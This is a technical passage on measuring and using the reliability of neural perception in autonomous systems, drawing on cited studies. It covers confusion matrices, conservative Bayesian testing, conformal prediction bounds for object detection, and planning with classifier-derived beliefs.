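Light matters more than distance for TaxiNet. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the Boeing images into bright and dark ones and found that the network's heading was right on 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the plane was on the centre line and pointing straight, the network reported both position and heading correctly in 964 bright images and 499 dark ones. It reported the right position but a left heading in 44 bright images and 621 dark ones. Darkness therefore probably accounts for most of the false "left" reports in the pooled table, so the table would mislead anyone who taxis only by day or only by night.

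A condition can also be a test that the software applies to the image. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived rules that use TaxiNet's internal values to identify images on which it is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed this check, and a separate table for them shows a heading accuracy of 76%, compared with 70% for all images. A user may rely on this table only when an image passes the check, and needs another plan for the remaining 18%. Uncertainty wrappers, described in a later section, extend this idea by looking up an error rate for the current conditions.

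Splitting the test data by more conditions leaves fewer cases in each table. Five distances, two light levels and three kinds of weather make 30 combinations, and showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 in every combination would take 900,000 independent pedestrians in total. Some combinations, such as snow at night, may hardly occur in the data. Engineers can merge conditions with similar error rates, but with few cases they can't tell whether the rates are similar.

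The miss rate for even a narrow range of distances is an average. The detector misses 13.5% of obstacles in the 11–20 m range, but the rates for the neighbouring ranges suggest that it misses fewer at 11 m and more at 20 m. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn that a distance-based table that ignores this variation and the sampling error may make an unsafe system appear safe. Their method puts confidence intervals around the probabilities and estimates how detection changes within each range using logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to yes-or-no outcomes. In tests of an emergency braking system in a driving simulator, their method gave cautious safety estimates, unlike simpler methods.

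### Operational profiles

To combine separate tables into one figure, engineers need to know how often each condition occurs in use. Software engineers call this the operational profile, a term that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) traces to Musa's work in 1993. If condition $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the inputs and has an error rate of $e_c$, the overall error rate is

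$$\text{error rate in use} = \sum_c w_c\, e_c.$$

TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright test images and 53.87% on the rest. Its overall accuracy of 70% implies that about 43% of the test images were bright. On these results, an airline that taxis in bright light 90% of the time should expect an accuracy of 0.9 × 91.25% + 0.1 × 53.87% = 87.5%, and one that does so 10% of the time should expect 57.6%.

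Knowing the profile also lets engineers test difficult conditions more heavily without distorting the result. If they had tested the yes/no pedestrian detector on equal numbers of pedestrians from day and night, its raw miss rate would have been 8.5%, but weighting the day and night results by 0.8 and 0.2 would recover the 4%. The larger night sample would also make the night estimate more precise, which is useful because most misses occur at night.

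In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same principle to the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input from the operational profile. They also measure how often small changes to an input make the label wrong, and they give a correct answer less weight if such changes would have produced an error. This uses more information from each labelled image, but it depends on an assumption about which small changes occur in practice.

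The profile is itself an estimate. If a fleet has recorded data only in summer, its operators can measure the error rate on dry roads precisely, but they still have to guess how many of next year's journeys will be in snow.

### Using evidence from before the test

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian reliability assessment takes into account what engineers knew before the test, such as results from simulation or from similar systems. The two approaches also give "95% confidence" different meanings, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. In the classical approach, a system whose failure rate exceeded the stated bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. In the Bayesian approach, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, given the test results and the earlier evidence.

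A Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few engineers could justify one, so a standard prior is often used instead, such as the uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, such priors can introduce a dangerously optimistic bias, because they add assumptions that nobody has evidence for.

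Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal $\epsilon$. The method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this statement for the one that gives the least confidence in the claimed bound $p$. If $p$ is above $\epsilon$ and the test of $n$ cases has no failures, the result is

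$$P(\text{rate} \le p) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

The worst prior places probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the bound. Of all the systems that are too unreliable, one just above the bound is the most likely to pass the test, because it is only slightly too unreliable.

Their example is the claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in the United States in 2013 (1.09 per 100 million miles). The classical calculation, which a widely cited RAND Corporation study used, requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the cars are 100 times safer than people needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

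The formula also applies to the pedestrian detector. Suppose the goal is a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 and the claim is 1 in 10,000. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, the test needs about 8,300 cases without a miss, compared with 30,000 for the classical test. With 10% prior confidence, it needs about 57,000. The number is so much lower at 90% because the test only has to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%.

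The result therefore depends almost entirely on where the 90% confidence before testing comes from. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a car with a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. Such high confidence is much harder to defend for a neural network on its own. Dong and colleagues offer their measurements as one source of that confidence.

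Failures greatly increase the amount of testing the conservative method requires. After one death, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.2 billion under a uniform prior. Salako and Muhammad extended the method to classifiers, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing something. Distinguishing the two in the records makes no difference until there is a failure. In one of their examples, after a single failure, an assessor who knew its type needed about 1,000 times as many further successes to regain 95% confidence as one who knew only that a failure had occurred.

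The extra information makes the result more cautious because a good classifier might almost never make one type of error. Observing that error therefore gives the assessor a strong reason to suspect that the classifier is not good. A record of "one failure" omits the type of error. In one version of the calculation, where the assessor could not rule out that a good classifier has almost no misses or almost no false alarms, no number of successes restored the confidence lost after the failure. This is a reason to keep the full confusion matrix even when the final claim concerns only the total error rate.

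Salako and Muhammad also allowed each outcome to depend on the previous one. As the run without failures grew, the guaranteed confidence at first rose, then fell towards zero. A poor system would also produce a very long run without failures if its failures came in clusters and the test stayed in easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found cases in which confidence was lower for a system with no failures than for one with some. It concluded that assuming independence sometimes has almost no effect and sometimes an effect far too large to ignore, so engineers have to check this for each assessment.

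### When the figures go out of date

How to update the reliability figures depends on what has changed. If the plane points left more often than before but the images for each heading look the same, the rows are still valid and only the Bayes' rule calculation needs repeating. If night operations become more common, only the weights of the bright and dark tables change. A condition that the test never covered requires new data. So does retraining the network or changing a decision threshold, and Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between such changes.

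Test results from one place may still support a reliability claim in another. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is about to move to a second. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles to support the claim about human drivers. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more. With 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the first city required from the start. The requirement can be higher because the assessor had 90% prior confidence in the engineering goal for the first city, but for the second has only the weaker belief that it is probably no more dangerous than the first.

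Engineers can detect some changes without new labels by tracking how often the network gives each report. In the test, TaxiNet reported "straight" for 50% of the images, "left" for 39% and "right" for 10%. A different mix of headings would change these shares, but it could raise the share of "straight" reports to at most 67.5%, which is the rate when every heading is straight. If the network reports "straight" for 80% of a large number of images at a new airport, the rows must have changed. The change could be an improvement, for instance because all the new images are bright. Unchanged shares are weaker evidence that the rows have stayed the same, because a shift in the headings can cancel a shift in the errors.

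Peper and colleagues compare the old table directly with labelled runs from the new environment. They use the runs to calculate a probability distribution for the new error rates, then find the probability that these rates lie inside the table's intervals. Suppose a detector missed 40 of 1,000 pedestrians in the original test, which gives an interval of 2.9% to 5.4%, and then misses 8 of 100 in a new city. With a uniform prior, the probability that the new miss rate lies in the old interval is about 9%. The method distinguished familiar from changed environments in two simple test systems, a simulated route-following task and a toy car that has to climb a hill.

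A high probability in this check can come from a table with wide intervals. If the original test had found 4 misses among 100 pedestrians, the old interval would run from 1.1% to 9.9%, and the same results from the new city would fit it with a probability of 68%. The estimated miss rate doubled in both cases, but the interval from the smaller original test is wide enough to include the doubled rate.

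## Putting tested error bounds around a point estimate

A confusion matrix suits a short list of states, but many point estimates are distances, positions or boxes. A planner that receives one of these needs a measure of how far off it may be. Conformal prediction, which dates from the late 1990s, puts a region around the estimate, sized from the model's errors on a calibration set. Engineers choose in advance how often the region may miss the true value, for example 10% of the time.

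### The split method

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, engineers keep the calibration data separate from the training data and take four steps:

1. Run the trained network on $n$ calibration images and record the size of each error, $s_i = |y_i - \hat y_i|$.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the allowed miss rate $\alpha$, compute $k = (n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up to a whole number, and take the $k$-th smallest error as the margin $q$.
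4. For every new image, report the region from $\hat y - q$ to $\hat y + q$.

With 99 calibration errors and an allowed miss rate of 10%, $k$ = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m and the network places a van 20 m ahead, the region runs from 19.2 m to 20.8 m.

If $k$ is larger than $n$, no finite margin is large enough. A miss rate of 10% therefore requires at least 9 calibration errors, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999.

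Step 1 can use any nonconformity score instead of the error, meaning any number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The region then contains every possible answer whose score is at most $q$.

### Why the margin works

The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent samples from the same source meet this condition. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) summarise the proof in terms of ranks in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. If the error on the new image is sorted together with the 99 calibration errors and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It is within the margin exactly when it takes one of the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90/100.

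For other values of $n$, the probability is $k/(n+1)$. Because $k$ is rounded up, this probability is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by at most $1/(n+1)$. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) gives the same limit. With a 90% target and about 100 calibration cases, the average coverage (the share of regions that contain the truth) is between 90% and 91%.

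The argument holds even if the errors don't follow a normal distribution or the network is inaccurate, though an inaccurate network gets a wide margin.

### One calibration set

The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets, but engineers usually have only one. If its 99 images happen to be easy, the margin will be too small and will cover less than 90% of later errors. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) gives the coverage from a single set as a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For 99 errors, the parameters are 90 and 10, so the coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets would produce a coverage below 85%.

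A larger calibration set reduces the spread in coverage. Timans and colleagues expect coverage within about 2 points of 90% for 1,000 cases and within about 0.5 points for 10,000. Engineers can also choose a larger margin by taking the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th. About 97% of calibration sets then give at least 90% coverage, but the average rises to 95% and the regions are usually wider than necessary. These figures assume that the cases are independent, and several cars from one photograph are not.

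### Sets of classes

For a classifier, the region is a set of labels. A common score is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the true class. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. An image with 70% for pedestrian, 19% for cyclist and 11% for empty road gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, while one with 91%, 7% and 2% gets {pedestrian}.

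The method does not need calibrated probabilities. Timans and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that adds the most probable classes until their probabilities sum to 99%. When they changed a detector's temperature to make it more overconfident, the simpler rule's sets contained the true class less than 99% of the time. When they made the detector underconfident, those sets grew to nearly all 80 classes. The conformal sets kept their coverage in both cases, though they grew when the miscalibration was severe. With the detector's original scores, the conformal sets contained at most four classes on average.

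### Boxes around railway signals

To contain the whole true box, a region must extend far enough on all four sides. If each side has its own 90% margin, the coverage of the whole box could be as low as 60%. Allowing each side a miss rate of 2.5% guarantees at least 90% coverage for the whole box but usually makes the region too large. Andéol and colleagues instead use the largest of the four errors as a single score. If the true box extends beyond the predicted one by 2, 5 and 3 pixels on three sides and lies inside it on the fourth, the score is 5.

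They tested both approaches on signals along French railways. They took 3,414 images from videos of 41 lines, marked 3,508 signals by hand, and used 1,914 of the images for calibration and the rest for testing. The target was 90%. They measured the size of the regions by "stretch", the square root of the enlarged box's area divided by the original's. A stretch of 1.35 means that the sides grew by roughly 35% and the area by 82%.

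An earlier test, in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), shows why the boxes need a margin. The original boxes fully contained only 10.6% of the signals the detector had found. Adding margins raised this to between 89% and 92%.

The next table gives the larger study's results for three detectors, two of which the researchers also trained further on railway images. The middle columns apply only to signals the detector found. The last column is for a guarantee that includes missed signals.

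| Detector | Coverage, found signals | Stretch, found signals | Stretch, all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 93% | 1.35 | unattainable |
| DETR | 99% | 1.81 | unattainable |
| DiffusionDet | 92% | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, further training | 94% | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, further training | 95% | 1.61 | 3.36 |

Coverage met the target for every detector. DETR's 99% is surprisingly high for a method that should average just over 90%, perhaps because few DETR boxes qualified for calibration. The researchers split the data by image rather than by railway line, so the test does not show what coverage would be on a line absent from the calibration set.

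### Objects that the detector missed

The middle columns omit missed signals because a margin can only be added to a box the detector has predicted. Andéol and colleagues therefore also tried to guarantee that the enlarged boxes leave no more than 10% of the signals uncovered, on average over images. No margin could achieve this for two of the detectors, because on too many images they had reported no signal and there was no box to enlarge.

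The further-trained YOLOv5m had the smallest margins of any detector for found signals, but by far the largest margins under this guarantee. It placed its boxes accurately but reported few of them, so they had to grow until they happened to cover signals elsewhere in the image. Stretched by a factor of 13, a box 20 pixels wide becomes about 260 pixels wide.

A better remedy is to report more boxes. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, first choose the score threshold below which the software discards a box, then the margin and the class sets. Their method builds on conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of a rate of yes-or-no misses. For losses $L_i$ between 0 and 1, it chooses the smallest setting $\lambda$ for which

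$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 accounts for the worst possible loss on the new image. With 99 calibration images and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the losses can total at most 9. If each loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this allows 9 misses and gives the same margin as before, the 90th smallest error.

The test used DETR on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With an allowed risk of 2% for the number of boxes, the method kept between 19 and 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss, although COCO images average about seven objects. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a planner would have to avoid many boxes that contain no object.

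The sizes of the regions also depended on how the researchers paired predicted boxes with real objects. With an allowed risk of 5% for location and 5% for class, pairing by position gave an average stretch of 1.06 but an average class set of 44 labels. Pairing by class reduced the sets to 1.04 labels but raised the stretch to 15. A mixture of the two gave a stretch of 1.4 and 8.7 labels, which fell to 1.04 and 0.9 when the researchers doubled both allowed risks. An average below one label means that some boxes received an empty set, which gives a planner no information about what the object is.

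### Poor coverage within a good average

As with calibration, a good average can hide poor results in one condition. If 5% of images are foggy, coverage of 92% in clear air and 52% in fog averages 90%. The guarantee still holds because it applies only to average coverage over all images.

Timans and colleagues measured a gap of this kind between objects of different sizes. They tested three kinds of margin on the people, bicycles, motorcycles, cars, buses and trucks that the detector had found in BDD100k, a collection of 70,000 road images. The fixed margin was the same for every object of a class. The scaled margin was proportional to the disagreement among five detectors. For the quantile margin, they trained extra outputs to predict a low and a high value for each side of the box. The widths are averages in pixels for one coordinate.

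| Margin | Width | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 51 | 91% | >99% | 97% | 77% |
| Scaled | 64 | 91% | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| Quantile | 52 | 91% | 98% | 94% | 80% |

A margin of about 25 pixels on either side is wider than necessary for a small object and too narrow for a lorry that fills half the image. To scale the margin to each object, the method divides each calibration error by the detectors' standard deviation, sorts the ratios, takes the one at the usual position, and multiplies it by the standard deviation for the new object. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, an object with a standard deviation of 10 pixels gets a margin of 20 pixels, and one with 30 gets 60. Scaling nearly removes the difference between small and large objects, but it requires running five detectors and makes the regions 24% wider.

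The standard deviation only has to be larger for difficult objects than for easy ones, because the calibration errors set the scale. Without this scaling, intervals from a deep ensemble on COCO contained the true box 21% of the time, and those from a detector with a variance head 8%. Conformal intervals around a single detector contained it 88% of the time, slightly below the 90% target, but were over four times as wide as the ensemble's.

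### Separate margins for groups

Engineers can also guarantee coverage in each group by running the method separately on each one. Each group's margin then comes only from its own calibration cases, such as foggy images or buses, so every group needs enough of them. COCO's validation images contain only 283 buses, and Timans and colleagues used about half of the images for calibration. With about 140 buses and an allowed miss rate of 1% for the class sets, the threshold for buses depends on the single calibration bus that the detector classified worst.

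The software must also be able to assign a new case to a group, so it can group objects by predicted size but not by true size. The true class is unknown too, so Timans and colleagues first compute a set of classes with 99% coverage and then use the largest margin among them. An object that may be a car or a bus gets the larger of the two margins, which often makes the region bigger than necessary. They multiply 99% by 90% to get a joint coverage of about 89%. This assumes the two kinds of error are independent, which is doubtful for a half-hidden car, but adding the miss rates of 1% and 10% also gives 89% coverage without that assumption.

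Smaller groups bring the guarantee closer to one that holds for each individual image, but never achieve it. Timans and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every input without assumptions about the data.

### When the planner changes the view

A robot's decisions affect which images its camera records. If engineers calibrate on images from one route and then enlarge the boxes around obstacles, the robot will take a wider route and view the obstacles from new angles, so the new images will no longer be exchangeable with the calibration images.

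*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by treating a whole room as one case. A room's score is the smallest margin that makes the boxes cover every visible obstacle from every position in a fixed sample. The margin therefore doesn't depend on the route, as long as the planner keeps to those positions. The method also sets the margin so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets. With 400 rooms and a target of 85%, this means calibrating for a miss rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

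For a four-legged robot avoiding chairs, the margin was 0.73 m on each side of a box, so a chair 0.5 m wide blocks nearly 2 m of floor at first. The blocked space shrinks as the robot moves, because the guarantee applies to all positions at once and the chair must lie inside every box. If the box from one view spans 2.0 to 4.0 m along a wall and the box from another spans 2.6 to 4.6 m, the chair must be between 2.6 and 4.0 m.

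In 30 real layouts with four to eight chairs in a room 8 m square, the robot stayed safe in 27 trials (90%). When the researchers calibrated on errors averaged over positions, the margin was 0.02 m and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials. The comparison strongly favours calibrating on whole rooms. The trials are weaker evidence for the 85% figure, because 27 safe trials out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 98%. Dixit and colleagues calibrated in simulation, so the formal guarantee applies to real rooms only if they resemble the simulated ones. The method also assumes that obstacles do not move.

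### Successive frames

A region with 90% coverage per frame will miss the true value in about 9 frames out of 90, and the misses may come in a row because neighbouring frames resemble each other. To cover a whole journey, engineers can divide the allowed miss rate by the number of time steps. For a 5% miss rate over 90 steps, each step is allowed 0.056%, and the method needs at least 1,799 recorded journeys to give a finite margin. Geng and colleagues warn that the bounds become too wide to be practical as the number of steps grows.

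*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats each journey as one case and uses its largest error as the score. The frames within a journey can then depend on each other in any way. But one place with bad visibility would set the margin for the whole route, so the paper divides the route into zones and calibrates each one separately. With seven zones and an overall miss rate of 5%, each zone is allowed a miss rate of about 0.7%.

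They tested this on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and the researchers gave the controller the true speed. They recorded 4,000 journeys and used half of them for calibration. They then used the error bounds and the known equations of motion to calculate every position the car could reach at each step. A narrower range of positions is more useful for proving that the car stays safe.

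| Error bounds | Widest range of positions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for the whole route | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Bounds that vary with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three zones | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven zones | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The distance from the start to the goal is about 0.95 on the same scale, so the single bound allows the car to be almost anywhere. Using seven zones gives a range half as wide as time-based bounds do, but the computation takes five times as long because a range that overlaps several zones must be followed separately in each. The guarantee also requires the car to use the same controller later as it did in the recorded journeys. Geng and colleagues extended the method to two-dimensional zones and to a small racing car with lidar, and again obtained narrower ranges than with time-based bounds.

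### When the calibration data no longer match

A margin or probability correction that is frozen after calibration loses its guarantee under distribution shift. Suppose a margin of 0.8 m covers 95% of errors by day and 70% by night. If one fifth of the calibration images are taken at night, overall coverage is 90%. In winter, when half of the images are taken at night, coverage drops to 82.5%.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change of this kind. Each calibration error gets a weight equal to its condition's current share of images divided by that condition's share of the calibration set. Day images get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and night images 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Engineers then sort the errors from smallest to largest and add up their weights in that order. The margin is the first error at which the running total reaches 90% of the sum of all the calibration weights plus the new image's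 weight. This margin is less precise, because 1,000 images with these weights carry about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. Engineers also have to know or estimate the new proportions, and images within each condition must still look the same as before.

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no estimate of the shift. It changes the miss rate used to compute the margin after every prediction:

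$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the last region missed the truth and 0 if it did not. With a target $\alpha$ of 10% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.9 points, which widens the region, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. The two balance only when there are nine successes for every miss. If the software also covers every possible answer whenever $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, the long-run miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of data.

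But the software needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A car may get one for the distance to a van, if a more accurate measurement follows as it approaches, but it may never get one for a pedestrian it failed to detect. The long-run average can also hold despite a run of misses when fog begins. Five misses in a row reduce $\alpha_t$ only from 10% to 5.5%, and the regions may then stay too wide after the fog clears.

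### Why a region is not a distribution

The interval from 19.2 m to 20.8 m does not show whether the van is more likely to be at 19.3 m or at 20 m, or how large the errors are in the 10% of cases outside it. Two networks could have the same interval even if one is off by 0.9 m in those cases and the other by 10 m. With a calibrated normal distribution, a planner can compute the chance that the van is closer than 19 m. The interval alone gives only an upper bound of about 10% on that chance, averaged over all images.

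Engineers can compute margins for several miss rates from the same calibration errors to estimate roughly how the errors are distributed. If the margin for each miss rate is fixed, this estimate is the same for a clear image and a foggy one, so it is closer to a detailed reliability figure than to a per-image probability. Bench and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to conformal intervals to get variances they could compare with other methods. This gives probabilities, but requires an assumption about the shape of the errors that conformal prediction does not need.

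## Using either kind of output in planning and in a safety calculation

A car's software seldom acts on a single image. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible world state, and updates it with each new image. To update the belief from either a point estimate or a per-image probability, the software first calculates how much more probable that output is in one state than in another.

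### One update for both outputs

With two states, Bayes' rule is simplest in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{pedestrian} \mid z)}{P(\text{none} \mid z)} = \frac{P(z \mid \text{pedestrian})}{P(z \mid \text{none})} \times \frac{P(\text{pedestrian})}{P(\text{none})}.$$

Here $z$ is the new output. The last fraction is the odds before it arrived, and the fraction multiplying them is the likelihood ratio.

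For a point estimate, engineers get both parts of the likelihood ratio from the confusion matrix by dividing each row by its total. The yes/no detector outputs "pedestrian" for 96% of images with a pedestrian and 2% of images without one, so that output has a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.02 = 48. Outside a school, where the probability of a pedestrian before the image is 30%, it raises the odds from 3/7 to 20.6, which is a probability of 95%. An output of "none" has a ratio of 0.04/0.98 = 0.041, which lowers the probability from 30% to the 1.7% calculated earlier.

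A per-image probability needs one more step, because it already includes the base rates of the data the model learned from. Dividing by those base rates removes them:

$$P(\text{image} \mid \text{state}) \propto \frac{p(\text{state} \mid \text{image})}{P_\text{data}(\text{state})}.$$

Suppose the probabilistic detector outputs 70%, and 10% of its training images contained a pedestrian. Dividing the output odds of 7/3 by the base-rate odds of 1/9 gives a likelihood ratio of 21. Outside the school, where the prior odds are 3/7, the odds become 3/7 × 21 = 9, so the belief is 90%. Software that skips the division would multiply 3/7 by 7/3 and get a belief of 50%, because it would count the rarity of pedestrians in the training data as evidence against this one.

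The ratio of 21 also follows from counting. In the earlier set of 1,000 images, the detector gave a score of 70% to 70 of the 100 images with a pedestrian and to 30 of the 900 without one, and (70/100)/(30/900) = 21. The division therefore gives the same ratio as a confusion matrix with one column per score. This works only if the score is calibrated and the base rates come from the data on which it is calibrated. If engineers fit a correction on a calibration set with a different share of pedestrians, they should use the base rates of that set.

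The software also has to allow for movement between images. Suppose a pedestrian on the road has a 5% chance of leaving before the next image, and an empty road has a 1% chance of a pedestrian entering. A 90% belief that a pedestrian is there then becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 85.6%. If the yes/no detector then reports "none", the belief drops to 20%, which is still far too high for the car to drive on at full speed.

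TaxiNet, the taxiway network, never output "right" for the 2,101 test images in which the plane pointed left, so the table has a zero for that error. If the software uses that zero as a probability and the network later makes the error, the belief in "left" becomes exactly zero, and no later output can raise it while the heading stays the same. Adding one to every count in the row avoids this by raising the estimated probability from zero to 1/2,104, or 0.05%.

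A planner can use the probability that a pedestrian is present to compare the expected harm of each action. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Stopping then has lower expected harm than continuing whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%. Outside the school, the car should stop even after a report of "none", because the probability is still 1.7%. On a road where 1% of images contain a pedestrian, the same report lowers the probability to 0.04%, so the car can continue.

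### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios from several images is correct only if the images' errors are independent given the true state. Errors in neighbouring video frames are far from independent. Suppose a car waiting at a junction records five nearly identical frames of a signpost, and the detector's output for each frame gives a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of "pedestrian". Multiplying the five ratios raises the odds by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024, which takes an initial probability of 50% to 99.9%, or 1% to 91%. If the five frames contain no more information than one, the correct probabilities are 80% and 3.9%.

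Extra frames of the same object can add no evidence. Suppose the network recognises 80% of pedestrians in every frame and misses the other 20% in every frame. Suppose it also mistakes 20% of signposts for pedestrians in every frame and never mistakes the rest. The first report of "pedestrian" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The next four frames will then give the same report whether the object is a pedestrian or a signpost, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. Perfect calibration on single frames doesn't prevent the mistake of treating these frames as independent evidence, which affects point estimates and per-image probabilities equally.

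The simplest remedy is to update the belief only when the view has changed, for instance after the car has moved several metres. Another is to raise each likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.2, the five frames together multiply the odds by 4, and with a power of 0.5, by 32. Engineers can choose the power that makes the final beliefs calibrated on recorded sequences, but a power that suits a moving car will be too high for a stationary one.

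Engineers can also test the network on five-frame sequences instead of single frames. For each true state, they count how many of the five frames produced a report of "pedestrian", and they use that count as a single output in the update. This measures the dependence between frames directly but requires many separate objects. A fourth approach adds the shared cause to the belief as another unknown, such as whether the network persistently misreads this object. The software can then consider both a persistent misreading and a real pedestrian as explanations for a run of identical reports.

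### Planning with a classifier's probabilities

Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, tested how well a planner works when its belief comes from an image classifier. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of an agent that has to choose actions without observing the state directly. Standard planning methods need the probability of every possible observation in every state, which nobody can specify for camera images. Schäfers and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead. After action $a$ and image $z$, the new belief is

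$$b'(s') \propto f(s' \mid z) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $f$ is the classifier's probability and $T$ is the known chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The planner also applies this update to labelled images while it prepares its plan, so the plan takes account of the classifier's mistakes.

The formula doesn't divide by base rates because the researchers assume that all visual states are equally common. They defend this by treating the previous belief and the image as two separate opinions and multiplying them. But the division is still needed when some classes were more common than others in the classifier's training data, as the drop from 90% to 50% outside the school shows.

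In their FlowerGrid task, an agent moves around a 25-cell grid and receives a photograph of a flower at each step. Each cell has its own species, so the flower indicates where the agent is. The agent has to pick one target flower, avoid the poisonous ones around it and reach a corner of the grid. Its moves succeed 60% of the time; otherwise it stays put or moves to a random neighbouring cell. In their Intersection task, a car has to decide when to cross using an unreliable siren detector and images of a traffic light. The car loses 1 point for waiting, 100 for crossing on red, and a further 200 for crossing in front of an ambulance.

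The table gives average scores over 1,000 attempts, with later rewards counting for less. Higher scores are better. All the methods use the same planning algorithm.

| Source of the belief | FlowerGrid | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect perception | 57.8 | −3.32 |
| All images so far | 56.6 | −3.57 |
| All images, uncertain ones given less weight | 56.5 | −4.11 |
| All images, uncertain ones discarded | 52.3 | −4.47 |
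| Current image only | 45.1 | −3.41 |
| No images | 24.3 | −15.4 |

In FlowerGrid, remembering past images closes 96% of the gap between no images and perfect perception, compared with 62% when using only the current image. If the classifier mistakes a flower for a species on the far side of the grid, a planner with memory can reject the answer because the agent cannot have travelled that far in one step. Memory helped only in FlowerGrid, where the classifier was least accurate. In Intersection, the method without memory scored slightly higher, and in two other tasks the two methods tied.

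FlowerGrid is also an easy test of the update because the agent receives a randomly chosen photograph of the species at each step, so the errors are independent given its position. A robot standing still in front of one flower would record the same misleading petals in every frame, and the scores do not show how the method would cope with that double counting.

### Ignoring uncertain images

Schäfers and colleagues also tried to protect the planner from bad images. One version discards an image when its uncertainty, usually measured with Monte Carlo dropout, exceeds a threshold. The belief then changes only according to the agent's movement and any other sensors. A second version averages the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for all states, giving the equal probabilities a weight equal to the uncertainty $u$, and discards the image once $u$ reaches 0.5. With two states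 and $u = 0.3$, a probability of 70% becomes 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 70% = 64%.

On clean images, both versions lowered the Intersection score, and discarding images also lowered the FlowerGrid score by several points. The researchers then added black and white specks to some images, which lowered the classifier's accuracy on them to about 40%. Stricter thresholds helped in Intersection when most images were noisy, but in FlowerGrid the planner did best with no threshold. Schäfers and colleagues suspect that the FlowerGrid classifier is uncertain between only a few species. An uncertain prediction that narrows the agent's location from 25 cells to three is still very informative, especially if the agent could not have reached two of the three.

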